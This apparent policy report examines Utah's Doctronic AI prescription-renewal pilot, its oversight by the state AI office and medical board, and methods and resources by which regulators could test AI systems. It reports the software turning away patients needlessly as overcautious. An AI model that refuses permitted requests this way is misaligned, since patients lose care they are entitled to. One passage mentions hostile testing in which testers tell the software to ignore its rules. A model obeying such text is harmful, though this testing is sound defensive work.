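About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a status report on its page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its physicians and its software disagreed, and all of them were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses. The office concluded that the safeguards still made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops kept the system from issuing controlled drugs.

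The pilot had produced no robust evidence of benefit. People had praised the round-the-clock service, the choice of languages and the thorough questions, but the office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases. While a physician approves every renewal, the office cannot tell from the pilot whether the software saves doctors' time, which was one of the main reasons for trying it.

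The first figures came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's account of the state's data sheet, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician did not agree, usually because they wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two agreed with the software in 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians also agreed with 69% of its decisions not to renew and thought the rest were too cautious.

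Out of every 100 requests, the software would approve 72. The first physician would accept about 66 of these, and the second would accept all but two of the rest. The software would turn away the other 28 patients, about nine of them unnecessarily. If the same rates held in a service that approved 10,000 renewals a year, neither physician would have signed about 300 of them without knowing more. Most of those patients would probably come to no harm, but nobody would have asked for the additional information.

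The 97% figure is generous, even allowing for the small sample. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, and would presumably have doubted some of the others too. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case largely on the information the software had collected, so a question it omitted would seldom show up as a disagreement. In the software's favour, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the AI office's slides for the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

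Adam Oskowitz, a physician and one of Doctronic's two chief executives, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians had found it overcautious. That could help the nine patients in 100 whom it turned away without good reason. But the published rates come from the cautious version. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, which has no rule restarting the 250-patient count after an update.

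### What the board changed

The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but the pilot changed soon after the board's letter. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which dealt mainly with critics' complaint that the software could not see patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows the software which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether her kidneys have got worse since the last prescription or a specialist has told her to stop taking a drug.

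The office considered requiring access to records, encouraging it, or making no change, and chose to encourage it. Under this approach, Doctronic should recommend that patients share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot was meant to help, including the 22% of Utah adults who, by one estimate, have no primary care provider.

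The office's main defence was that ordinary care is not much better. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. The board's letter is weak on this point because it compared the software with what a careful doctor should do. The office's comparison with what busy doctors actually do is the fairer test of whether patients will be worse off.

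The comparison has limits, and the memo describes most of them. Pharmacists and emergency doctors see the patient in person. As a pharmacist pointed out in Drug Topics (2026), pharmacists can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot. The pilot also covers long-term illness, where past test results matter most.

The memo is less convincing on the list of drugs. The office justified its soft approach partly by arguing that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. But the same memo says test results are relevant for metformin and statins, which are both on the list. It also proposes that Doctronic hold current laboratory results before renewing any of three blood thinners, and hold basic blood test results for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

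Those proposals came out of concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Clinicians working with the state had reviewed the list before the launch and removed several drugs, but missed flecainide. This is the best evidence in the case for the board's view that it is useful, because it found a problem in a plan that other doctors had already approved.

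The memo also addressed liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Its later slides listed as changes updated terms, tighter record requirements, the removal of one drug and outside validation of Doctronic's data.

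The board had less success in getting a formal role. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record a long discussion with the AI office, academics and two representatives of the FSMB, which had no guidance on autonomous AI. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The chair, Alan Smith, asked whether the board had the authority to propose a working group with the AI office.

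According to Boyd, a joint working group existed by August. The AI office had also asked the board to help it assess about 40 new proposals. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, had written to the board on 25 June urging it to argue for strong safeguards.

### The October pilots

Utah approved more ambitious services before it had finished with the first. In October it announced three pilots that could eventually run without a person reviewing each case (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In two of them, August AI will authorise routine refills and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programmes for women. Neither had begun by 8 October.

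The third pilot, from Nolla Health, is the first in which software may write an initial prescription. It treats acne in adults for $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients send photographs of their faces and answer questions, and the software picks from a fixed set of approved creams and other topical products. It does not handle severe acne. The pilot has three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them every day. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

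Nolla's software therefore does more than Doctronic's, since it must diagnose the patient, and physicians check fewer of its patients in advance. This arrangement is defensible because wrongly prescribing an acne cream will usually do much less harm than wrongly prescribing a blood thinner. The larger danger is probably that the photograph shows something other than acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this figure, like Doctronic's early ones, comes from the company.

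The AI office had learned from the first agreement. The office's later agreement with Nolla's parent company forbids any term that limits the company's liability for harm caused by the software's output. The office must see the terms before launch, and auditors it has vetted can get data from the company. According to the company, Nolla worked with the medical board as well as the AI office before it started, so this time the board knew beforehand.

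The October announcement included outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The office also signed contracts with two of the state's big health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

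*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November, ten months after the launch, that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service, or the office was keeping the checks for longer than the agreement required. Either way, Utah's evidence on Doctronic is about an AI tool, not the kind of AI practitioner that worried the board.

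On 24 November the AI office and state representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft bill for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the bill would let AI diagnose, treat or prescribe without "meaningful review" only under a sandbox agreement, which could not waive malpractice liability. Companies that control such systems would face malpractice claims as healthcare providers do.

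Under the definition of meaningful review, a licensed clinician must judge each output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and must be able to change it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards does not count, nor does review by a clinician with too many cases to judge each one properly. The later phases of both pilots have no meaningful review by this definition, which is close to what the board said in April. The bill would still let them go ahead. Sandbox agreements are between the company, the AI office and the agency that regulates the activity, so the board would remain an adviser unless lawmakers gave it more authority.

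### What outside scholars made of it

Michelle Mello, who teaches health policy and law at Stanford, was the most sympathetic of the academic critics. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Stanford Law School, 2026), she argued that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many long-term prescriptions change little and doctors get no pay for renewing them by email. She objected that there was little evidence from before the launch, that there was no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings, and that the company disclaimed liability. Doctors also use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up, and automatic renewal removes that opportunity.

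Utah has since acted on most of this list. It published figures in May, started an independent review and challenged the liability clause. It also put Mello on its healthcare advisory group, according to the office's slides. The office appears to listen to criticism, though it took these steps after patients had started using the service.

Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen of Harvard and a colleague from Emory University examined the pilot's legal and ethical problems in an article described in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. In a letter to the AI office on 13 May, Public Citizen (2026) drew on their article and Mello's and warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

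Gerke asks whether the FDA should have reviewed the software as a device, and also whether federal law lets software prescribe at all or allows only licensed humans to do so. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows software to prescribe, although Utah has waived its own rules.

Like Daniel Aaron and Christopher Robertson, Eric Bressman thinks that federal device law covers the pilot. He argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that Doctronic's system is a device under the FDA's own guidance documents. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is the practice of medicine, which is for the states to regulate. Bressman notes that a bill before Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, and infers that the law is at best unsettled until the bill passes.

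The scholars have the stronger case on devices. The FDA has already cleared UpDoc's insulin software as a device, even though adjusting doses looks like medical practice. Software that decides whether someone should keep taking a blood thinner seems to be the same kind of thing. Utah's agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Bressman reported in April that the company said it had not been in touch with the FDA.

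Bressman's larger complaint is that companies set their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator that these are good enough, and promise to study the results after launch. The agreement lists measures but sets no pass marks for them, which supports his complaint. He wants national standards of competence for clinical AI, like those that medical schools and licensing examinations adopted after the Flexner Report exposed the poor state of American medical training in 1910. His proposal would take the decision away from Utah's AI office without giving it to the state's medical board.

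### Scoring the board and the AI office

The AI office meets most of the requirements for a competent overseer better than the medical board does, largely because the legislature gave it powers and staff. The board clearly knows more about the work being overseen.

| | Medical board | AI office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Weak: advises the licensing division | Strong inside the sandbox; none over federal law |
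| Knowledge of the work | Strong | Borrowed from clinicians it chooses |
| Ability to test | None so far | Partial, and mostly through others |
| Staff and money | Weak | Better, but stretched |
| Independence | From AI companies, though not from doctors | No stake in any company, but a stake in the sandbox |

The AI office can demand data from a pilot, change its terms or end it, and in May it showed that it would tighten the terms. But it has these powers only over companies that want a waiver. A company that decides it doesn't need one, perhaps because it keeps a doctor nominally in charge, is outside the sandbox and the office's authority. The medical board could not make the office tell it about the pilot.

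The flecainide case is the reason to rate the board's knowledge above the office's. The office can hire or consult doctors as good as the board's, and evidently did, but it missed a problem that members of the state's boards noticed within months, perhaps because they had no part in designing the plan and no reason to want it finished.

Testing is the weakest point for both the AI office and the medical board. The published concordance rates came from Doctronic's own physicians reviewing its cases. The AI office arranged an independent evaluation only after the launch, but the board could not have done one at all because it has no staff to run it and no right to the records.

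Six people from the AI office attended the board's June meeting. The board had only three more meetings planned that year, and its members also treat patients. At that pace, it could comment on 40 proposals but would not have time to study them. The office also seems uncomfortable, since it asked for help.

Boyd and Steinagel told the board that the state had no interest in the financial success of any company, and there is no evidence that it had. However, the office does need its sandbox to look worthwhile. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Utah the first state "to safely evaluate" AI of this kind on the first day, before it had any results. The board's members had the opposite incentive, because they belong to the professions whose work the software would take over.

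## Whether a professional regulator can test an AI system

Utah's medical board could recognize a bad prescription renewal, but it had no way to find out how often Doctronic's software produced one. A proper test would have measured that rate. Parts of such a test need engineers, but much of it consists of deciding what a good answer is, which professional regulators already do when they judge complaints.

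### What a test involves

Suppose a state medical board wants to test software that renews prescriptions for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Lisinopril is safe for most patients, but it can harm an unborn child and raise potassium to dangerous levels in people with kidney disease.

The board first needs test cases like the ones the software will handle. Past renewal requests from clinics are a good source if they include the untidy ones, such as a patient who gets the name of her other medicine wrong or can't remember her last blood test. Textbook cases usually contain every fact that matters, so software that never asks the right question can still do well on them. But clinic records leave out people who have no doctor, and a cheap online service will attract many of them.

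Someone then has to decide the right answer to each case, and professionals disagree about this more than outsiders might expect. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports that in the clinical examinations for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. It also cites a study of computing education in which 28 graders who shared a marking scheme showed almost no agreement with one another.

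A medical board should not treat one physician's opinion as the truth. Two physicians could judge each case separately before seeing what the software did, and a third could settle their disagreements. If good physicians still differ, the board can accept either answer.

A regulator could save time by having another AI model mark the answers, but a marker's quirks affect every case, so adding cases does not average them out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates this effect for six current models acting as markers. On three of four benchmarks, a single AI marker would fall short of the usual standard of reliability however many questions it marked. Two markers with 30 questions usually did better than one marker with any number of questions. The same problem arises when one physician marks every case.

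The board should also grade errors by severity before it sees any results, because a company that grades its errors after seeing them can decide that they were minor. A healthy patient who is needlessly sent to a doctor loses an afternoon, but renewing lisinopril for a woman who has just said she is pregnant could harm her baby. Without grades, software that is wrong in 1% of cases, all of them dangerous, would look better than software that is wrong in 5%, all of them needless referrals.

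Software with good average results can still do badly for some groups of patients. The board would want separate results for groups such as people with kidney disease, people over 80 and people who answer in Spanish.

Some of the testing should be hostile. Testers might photograph somebody else's pill bottle or tell the software to ignore its rules. Security specialists know which tricks work on language models, and pharmacists know what people say when they want a drug they shouldn't have. Hostile testing shows what can go wrong but gives little idea of how often it will, because most patients are not trying to cause trouble.

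Finally, the board has to repeat the test when the software changes. It could run the new version on the old cases and ask physicians to mark only those where the decision has changed, for example 60 out of 3,000. The board also needs some new cases, in case the developer has tuned the software to the old ones. Marking only the changed results works less well for legal drafting, where almost every letter would be worded differently.

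In its 2026 guidance, the Financial Reporting Council suggests a similar mix for audit tools, including ordinary cases, unusual ones and cases aimed at known weaknesses.

### How many cases are enough

If the software makes no dangerous errors in the test, the board can work out how high the rate of such errors could plausibly be, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous error in any one case. The chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*, so the chance of avoiding one in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The board looks for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

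(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a run with no errors would have been less than 5%.

| Cases with no dangerous error | 95% upper limit | Errors this would allow in 10,000 renewals |
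|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Physicians in Utah check the first 100 patients in advance for Nolla and the first 250 for Doctronic. The top two rows show that even a perfect record in those phases would prove little. Software that made a dangerous error once in every 200 cases would have a 29% chance of getting through 250 without one. One error in 250 cases would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.9%.

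The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the software will handle, that the software stays the same, and that the cases are independent. Three renewals for one patient use the same set of answers, so they count for little more than one case. The formula also assumes that the markers notice every error. If they catch only four in five, the limit after 250 cases with no errors found is 1.5%, not 1.2%.

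A company could also get around the formula by repeating the test until it gets a batch with no failures. If its software fails 3% of the time and it tries 14 separate batches of 100 cases, it has about an even chance of getting at least one perfect batch to show the board. The board therefore needs the results of every batch.

Small groups of patients need more cases than a random sample supplies. If 5% of the people in a 3,000-case test have kidney disease, finding no errors in those 150 cases lowers the limit for them only to 2%. To lower it to 0.5%, the board would need 600 such patients. Doctronic's agreement covers 192 drugs, so its 250 patients would average little more than one per drug.

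### One mistake, many patients

An error rate of one in 1,000 means something different for software than for doctors. If 1,000 doctors each handle 1,000 prescription renewals and get one wrong, the 1,000 mistakes will have many causes, such as tiredness or a misread dose, and fixing one won't prevent the others. Complaints can still lead the board to a doctor who makes 20 mistakes instead of one.

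If one system handles all million renewals and also gets 1,000 wrong, its mistakes may all have the same cause. For example, many salt substitutes contain potassium, which adds to the risk from lisinopril. If the system doesn't check whether patients use them, and one patient in 1,000 uses enough to be in danger, it will make the same mistake with every one of those patients.

A random sample of 250 patients has a 78% chance of including nobody in this group, but a pharmacist who thought of salt substitutes could expose the fault with one invented patient. A test therefore needs random cases to estimate the overall error rate, and deliberately chosen cases to find faults that always affect the same people. Choosing those cases well takes knowledge of the work, which is the strongest reason to involve a professional regulator in testing.

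Complaints can expose a repeated error if the people it affects can notice it. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 university students about code in 546 sittings and recorded their grades without a human reviewing them first. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Of the 23 appeals, 13 came from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every affected student.

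Every student knew their grade and had reason to object if it looked wrong, and all appeals went to the same course staff. A patient whose potassium is slowly rising feels nothing at first, and may never connect the rise with a prescription renewal.

### Examination passes and agreement with doctors

A regulator could have an AI system sit the professional licensing examination. However, Liam McCoy doubted that a model's success in one exam would carry over to other work, and models can also give a wrong answer to a question they have just answered correctly.

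*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

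A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. An examination measures the chance of being right on a single try, but a patient who renews a drug every three months needs the model to be right four times a year.

The researchers picked questions that a leading model had already answered incorrectly, so a medical board can't use their results to estimate how often software would get renewals wrong. The results do matter for services like Nolla's, which diagnose from photographs, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. An examination is still useful for screening, since software that fails one should go no further.

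The other cheap measure is the concordance rate, which Utah published for Doctronic. It works badly when the software is better than the doctors. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

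The researchers could score both the system and the physicians because each case had a known diagnosis. If they had instead measured how often the system agreed with the physicians on the hard cases, the two could have agreed on the right diagnosis in at most 36% of cases, the share the physicians got right, and on the same wrong diagnosis in at most 17%, the share the system got wrong. The system would therefore have scored no more than 53%, while software that copied the physicians, mistakes included, would have scored 100%.

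The comparison gives the system some advantage, since hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston by comparing its recommendations with doctors', according to Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026). If the researchers report only how often the two match, that test will not show how patients would fare either.

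Concordance with doctors' decisions is a better guide for routine renewals, which doctors usually get right and which seldom have a known answer to check against. The board should still send disagreements to reviewers who don't know which answer came from the software. It should also send them some of the agreements, because the doctor and the software can miss the same thing.

### The FRC's review of six audit firms

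A regulator can also leave the testing to the firms that use the software and inspect how they test it. The main example is the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which examined how Britain's six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify that automated tools are reliable and suitable for audits. It covered tools that auditors use to assess risks or gather evidence, such as programs that search a company's journals for unusual entries.

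In April 2024 the FRC asked the firms for information and supporting documents. It met each firm that summer and compared their answers in the autumn. It also inspected policies and forms, and followed a small sample of tools through the certification process. Its method did not include running the tools on cases of its own.

All six firms tested tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result or by reviewing its code. But some had no formal written policy, and only two recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form. Some older tools had never been through the formal process. Most firms used the same process for every tool they certified centrally, regardless of the tool's risk.

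Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and usually relied on the staff member responsible for it to notice the change. Two asked these "owners" for a yearly confirmation, and one recertified every tool at least every three years. Relying on owners is reasonable for software that a firm writes itself, but riskier for a tool that depends on an outside company's model.

None of the six firms formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, and typically did so to manage software licences. The FRC's text refers only to usage targets at one firm, though Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* gives the impression that the firm had indicators of quality. KPMG's head of audit quality told Accountancy Age that assessing AI's effect on quality was "a subjective matter", and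 that the firm carefully tracked how widely staff had adopted its tools.

Assessing an audit takes judgement, so KPMG is partly right, but regulators make such judgements every year. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), the FRC rated 79% of 116 inspected audits as good or needing only limited improvements. In principle, the FRC could record which tools each audit used and compare the grades.

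In practice, the comparison would be too imprecise. If half of the 116 audits had used a tool, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The groups would also differ in other ways. Firms outside the largest six probably have fewer tools, and only 46% of their inspected audits earned the better grades.

The FRC could get a clearer answer by commissioning a set of realistic company ledgers with known frauds hidden in them and asking all six firms to run their tools on it. It would then know what share of the frauds each tool caught and how many innocent entries each one flagged. The firms would run the tests on their own systems, so the FRC would need accountants to design the frauds but would not need a laboratory.

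The FRC describes its thematic reviews as deliberately narrow, and this one left out generative AI. At the time, the firms used it for chatbots and other office aids, which fell outside the FRC's definition of an audit tool. The firms admitted that their certification processes might not deal with the extra risks of AI, and were planning changes, which the FRC urged them to make as soon as possible. The FRC did not name the firms behind particular findings, and it said that the practices it described were not requirements.

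By July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write audit documents, according to the FRC's annual review. The 2025 review had left out generative AI, but firms now use it for the work that review covered. The FRC has mostly responded with advice. It issued guidance in March, and it told firms in the annual review that their certification and monitoring had to keep up with the technology. It is also putting more weight on firms' quality management systems, which makes it more important that firms test their tools well.

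In June 2026 the FRC opened an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox. ICAEW's *Last chance for audit firms to join FRC's Tech and AI Sandbox* describes it as being for firms with something ready to test, pilot or release to a few teams. According to the FRC's *Audit Tech and AI Sandbox* (2026), a firm can expect three 90-minute meetings over three or four months. The FRC will discuss how auditing standards apply to the firm's tool, but will not approve the tool in advance or examine the risk of adopting it. The sandbox suspends no rules, unlike Utah's. The FRC should learn a good deal about what firms are building, but not how often the tools fail.

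### Who should run the tests

Inspecting a firm's own testing has advantages. The firm has the software, the data and the engineers, and it can keep testing after every update. The regulator also avoids becoming the product's guarantor, which may be one reason the FRC refuses to endorse products. If the FRC approved a tool, auditors might well check its output less carefully.

The weakness of inspecting a firm's own testing is that the firm chooses the cases and decides what counts as an error. After the FRC's review, the public knew that six large firms had certification processes of varying maturity, but not whether any of their tools worked well. Inspection also depends on the firm being able to run a proper testing programme, which a doctor who works alone or a two-partner law firm can't do.

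A regulator that ran its own tests would get independent results it could compare across products. The computing need not cost much. The AI examiner in *Explain Your Code* cost at most $1.37 per sitting in AI usage, on average. If a conversation about a prescription cost the same, 3,000 of them would come to about $4,100. But if two physicians each spent five minutes marking every conversation, they would need 500 hours between them. Medical boards could share the work by building one bank of cases, since a drug such as lisinopril carries the same risks in every state.

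A shared bank of cases would not give the boards access to the software. A board would need the right to test the exact version that patients use and to be told when it changes, and most boards have no such right.

Testing before launch also cannot find the rarest errors. To rule out a rate of one dangerous mistake per 20,000 renewals, a board would need about 60,000 cases without one. Only records of real use contain that many cases, and the company holds them. So a regulator that runs its own tests would still have to inspect the company's monitoring.

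Accredited outside testers could do the technical work for several regulators at once. Britain already lets private approved bodies assess riskier medical devices. The FRC's guidance treats outside assurance as useful but says a firm may still want to test a tool in its own setting. This is sensible because a model that does well in general may do badly on the leases in one company's contracts.

The usual objection is that a company that picks and pays its tester will tend to pick a lenient one. Auditors face the same problem because their clients pay them. A regulator could reduce it by collecting the fee and assigning the tester itself. It could also keep the test cases secret and demand the raw results. To check the testers, it could occasionally send them software with known faults and see whether they found them.

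The most realistic arrangement for most medical boards seems to be for professionals to write the cases, agree on the answers and grade the errors, while outside testers run the software and try to break it. The FRC may not need outside testers at first, because the firms it inspects can run a common test themselves.

The SRA could start with an even smaller test, since it already licenses the firms concerned. Before Garfield moves to checking only a sample of its documents, the SRA could give it 300 old small-claims files, including some where the supposed debtor owed nothing, and ask two litigators to mark Garfield's drafts. If none contained a serious error, the SRA could put the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at 1%. It would then have to decide whether one bad claim in 100 was acceptable to the people receiving the claims.

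## Staff, money, legal powers and shared expertise

Medical boards already have some of the people they would need to test AI systems. Their bigger shortage is money they can freely spend, and their biggest is legal rights to see the software.

### Budgets, staff and caseloads

California's medical board, one of the largest in the United States, is struggling with its existing workload. Complaints about doctors rose by 24% in the year to June 2026, to 12,047, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026). The backlog in the unit that first reads them rose by 72%. That unit took 162 days on average to deal with a complaint, and a separate state unit that investigates the more serious cases took another 549 days. Where the board brought formal charges, the whole process lasted about three years. The board's *Administrative Summary* (2026) lists 14 vacancies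 among 184.1 permanent posts.

Texas has a similar problem. The Texas Medical Board's *Legislative Appropriations Request for Fiscal Years 2028 and 2029* (2026) reports that staff answer only about 53% of calls and licensees can wait more than 45 minutes to get through. The board attributes part of the demand to a new duty to verify that applicants and licensees are lawfully present in the country.

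North Carolina's experience is more encouraging. Its board opened 3,938 cases in 2025, 76% more than in 2020, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Early that year it doubled its complaints team by hiring nine people, and it cleared a large backlog while new complaints reached a record. A board can evidently expand quickly when it has the money and knows what kind of worker it needs.

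Lawyers' regulators are under strain too. The State Bar of California opened more than 21,000 discipline cases in the year to June 2025, up 17%, according to its *2025 Annual Discipline Report*. In July 2025 it finished reorganising its discipline office, partly because it had lost staff through a voluntary workforce reduction programme, according to its *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report*.

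The PCAOB is far richer than any state board, but it is shrinking. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, it expected to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, down from 864 a year earlier. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board has since approved another cut, which the SEC must still approve.

The table adds figures from the Texas Medical Board's *Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Budget* (2025) and the Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025).

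| Regulator | Money | People | Its own computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Board of California | $95.2m income and $84.0m spending, 2025–26 (projected) | 184.1 posts | $3.7m, 2024–25 |
| Texas Medical Board | About $44m collected in 2026; about $23.8m it may spend | 270 budgeted posts | 27.8 posts |
| North Carolina Medical Board | $16.2m income and $18.7m spending, 2024–25 | Nine added for complaints in 2025 | $0.4m on IT and software |
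| PCAOB | $362.1m budget for 2026; $350m proposed for 2027 | 817 expected at the end of 2026 | Plans to upgrade its analytical tools by 2030 |

The computing column may make boards look better equipped than they are. The Texas board's technology staff run its own systems, and it wants extra money for things like cybersecurity, document handling and a better call centre. People who can maintain a licensing database may not know how to find out when a language model will give bad advice about a blood thinner.

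Boards are better placed to supply the professional expertise a test needs than the technical expertise. Texas has a panel of more than 700 expert physicians who review cases. Marking a 3,000-case test would take about 500 hours, or about 43 minutes each if the whole panel shared the work. A large board could therefore probably find enough doctors, but it would still need technical staff.

### Who pays

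California's medical board was due to get about 98% of its 2025–26 income from doctors' licence applications and renewals. Dividing the previous year's renewal income by the number of paid renewals gives about $1,130 per doctor for a two-year licence. An AI company whose software saw as many patients as 100 doctors would pay the board nothing, though the board might have to handle complaints about it.

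AI could also reduce the income of regulators that rely on practitioners' fees. If it took over enough routine work that 5% fewer doctors renewed their licences, the Californian board would lose about $4 million a year. Boards are not losing income this way yet, and North Carolina's number of licensees is growing fast.

One test would not cost much. At an assumed $200 an hour, 500 hours of physicians' time would cost $100,000, plus a few thousand dollars for running the software and whatever the technical staff charged. That is about 0.1% of what California's board spends in a year. For North Carolina's board, which is spending more than it earns, it is a quarter of annual spending on IT and software. The cost would recur with each major update and each new product.

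Doctors could reasonably object to paying for the oversight of their competitors. The obvious solution is to charge those companies, as the FDA does. Congress allowed it to collect about $1.78 billion from device makers over the five years to September 2027. That is about $356 million a year, or about as much as the PCAOB's entire annual budget. A company seeking clearance for an ordinary device paid a standard fee of about $24,000 in 2025.

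The SRA already charges the English law firms it authorises as well as individual solicitors, so an AI law firm such as Garfield.Law contributes to the cost of its own regulation. In audit, the PCAOB charges the companies whose accounts are audited, along with brokers and dealers. These charges total $306 million for 2026, including $25.7 million from brokers and dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Britain's FRC raises levies from both the audit profession and companies. Charging clients would be harder in medicine, where the clients are patients.

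New fees would help only if the regulator could spend them. The Texas board collected $42.8 million in fiscal year 2025 but operated on about $21.2 million, because the legislature decides how much it may spend. Much of the rest goes into the state's general revenue. The board told the state that its ability to raise money "is not the limiting factor". A fee on AI companies could therefore raise money for Texas without paying for any engineers.

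The board also had to predict its needs three years ahead, because it submitted its request in August 2026 for a budget period that ends in August 2029. AI developers often release several models in one year. Lawmakers had already told the board to develop a continuing education resource without funding it, and a legislature that made medical boards responsible for AI might also fail to fund that work.

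Private funding did not protect the PCAOB from cuts, since the SEC controls its budget. Staff account for about 75% of its spending. During consideration of the 2026 budget, one board member expressed concern about keeping talented staff and developing "higher skilled, technology-enabled capacity", according to the law firm King & Spalding. In its new strategic plan, which runs to 2030, the PCAOB promises better analytical tools and standards that fit modern audit technology, which it is trying to deliver with fewer people.

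### The right to see the software

More money would not give boards legal power over people they don't license. North Carolina's board can discipline its licensees. It also registers some people and organisations, but it cannot discipline registered individuals, so merely adding AI companies to a register would achieve little. In 2024–25 California's board closed 1,586 complaints because it had no jurisdiction over them.

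Boards have some power to demand evidence. When California's board investigates a complaint, it can use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, but the process is slow and expensive. In the first 11 months of 2025–26, the state Attorney General's office charged the board $283,211 for work on enforcing subpoenas. Subpoenas suit investigations into something that may have gone wrong. A board could not normally use them to get test results every quarter from a developer in another state, or to be notified when a new model replaces the old one.

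The SRA and the FRC can get some of this information through the firms they regulate. But a small firm that rents its software may not have the data, and the regulator usually cannot make the supplier provide it.

When no licensee is involved, the regulator usually has to rely on the law against unauthorised practice. Such cases are a small part of medical boards' work. Of the 3,938 cases that North Carolina opened in 2025, unlicensed practice was the main allegation in 25. In California, investigations of unlicensed activity took an average of 525 days. An AI company might replace its model more than once in that time.

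### The case of "Emilie"

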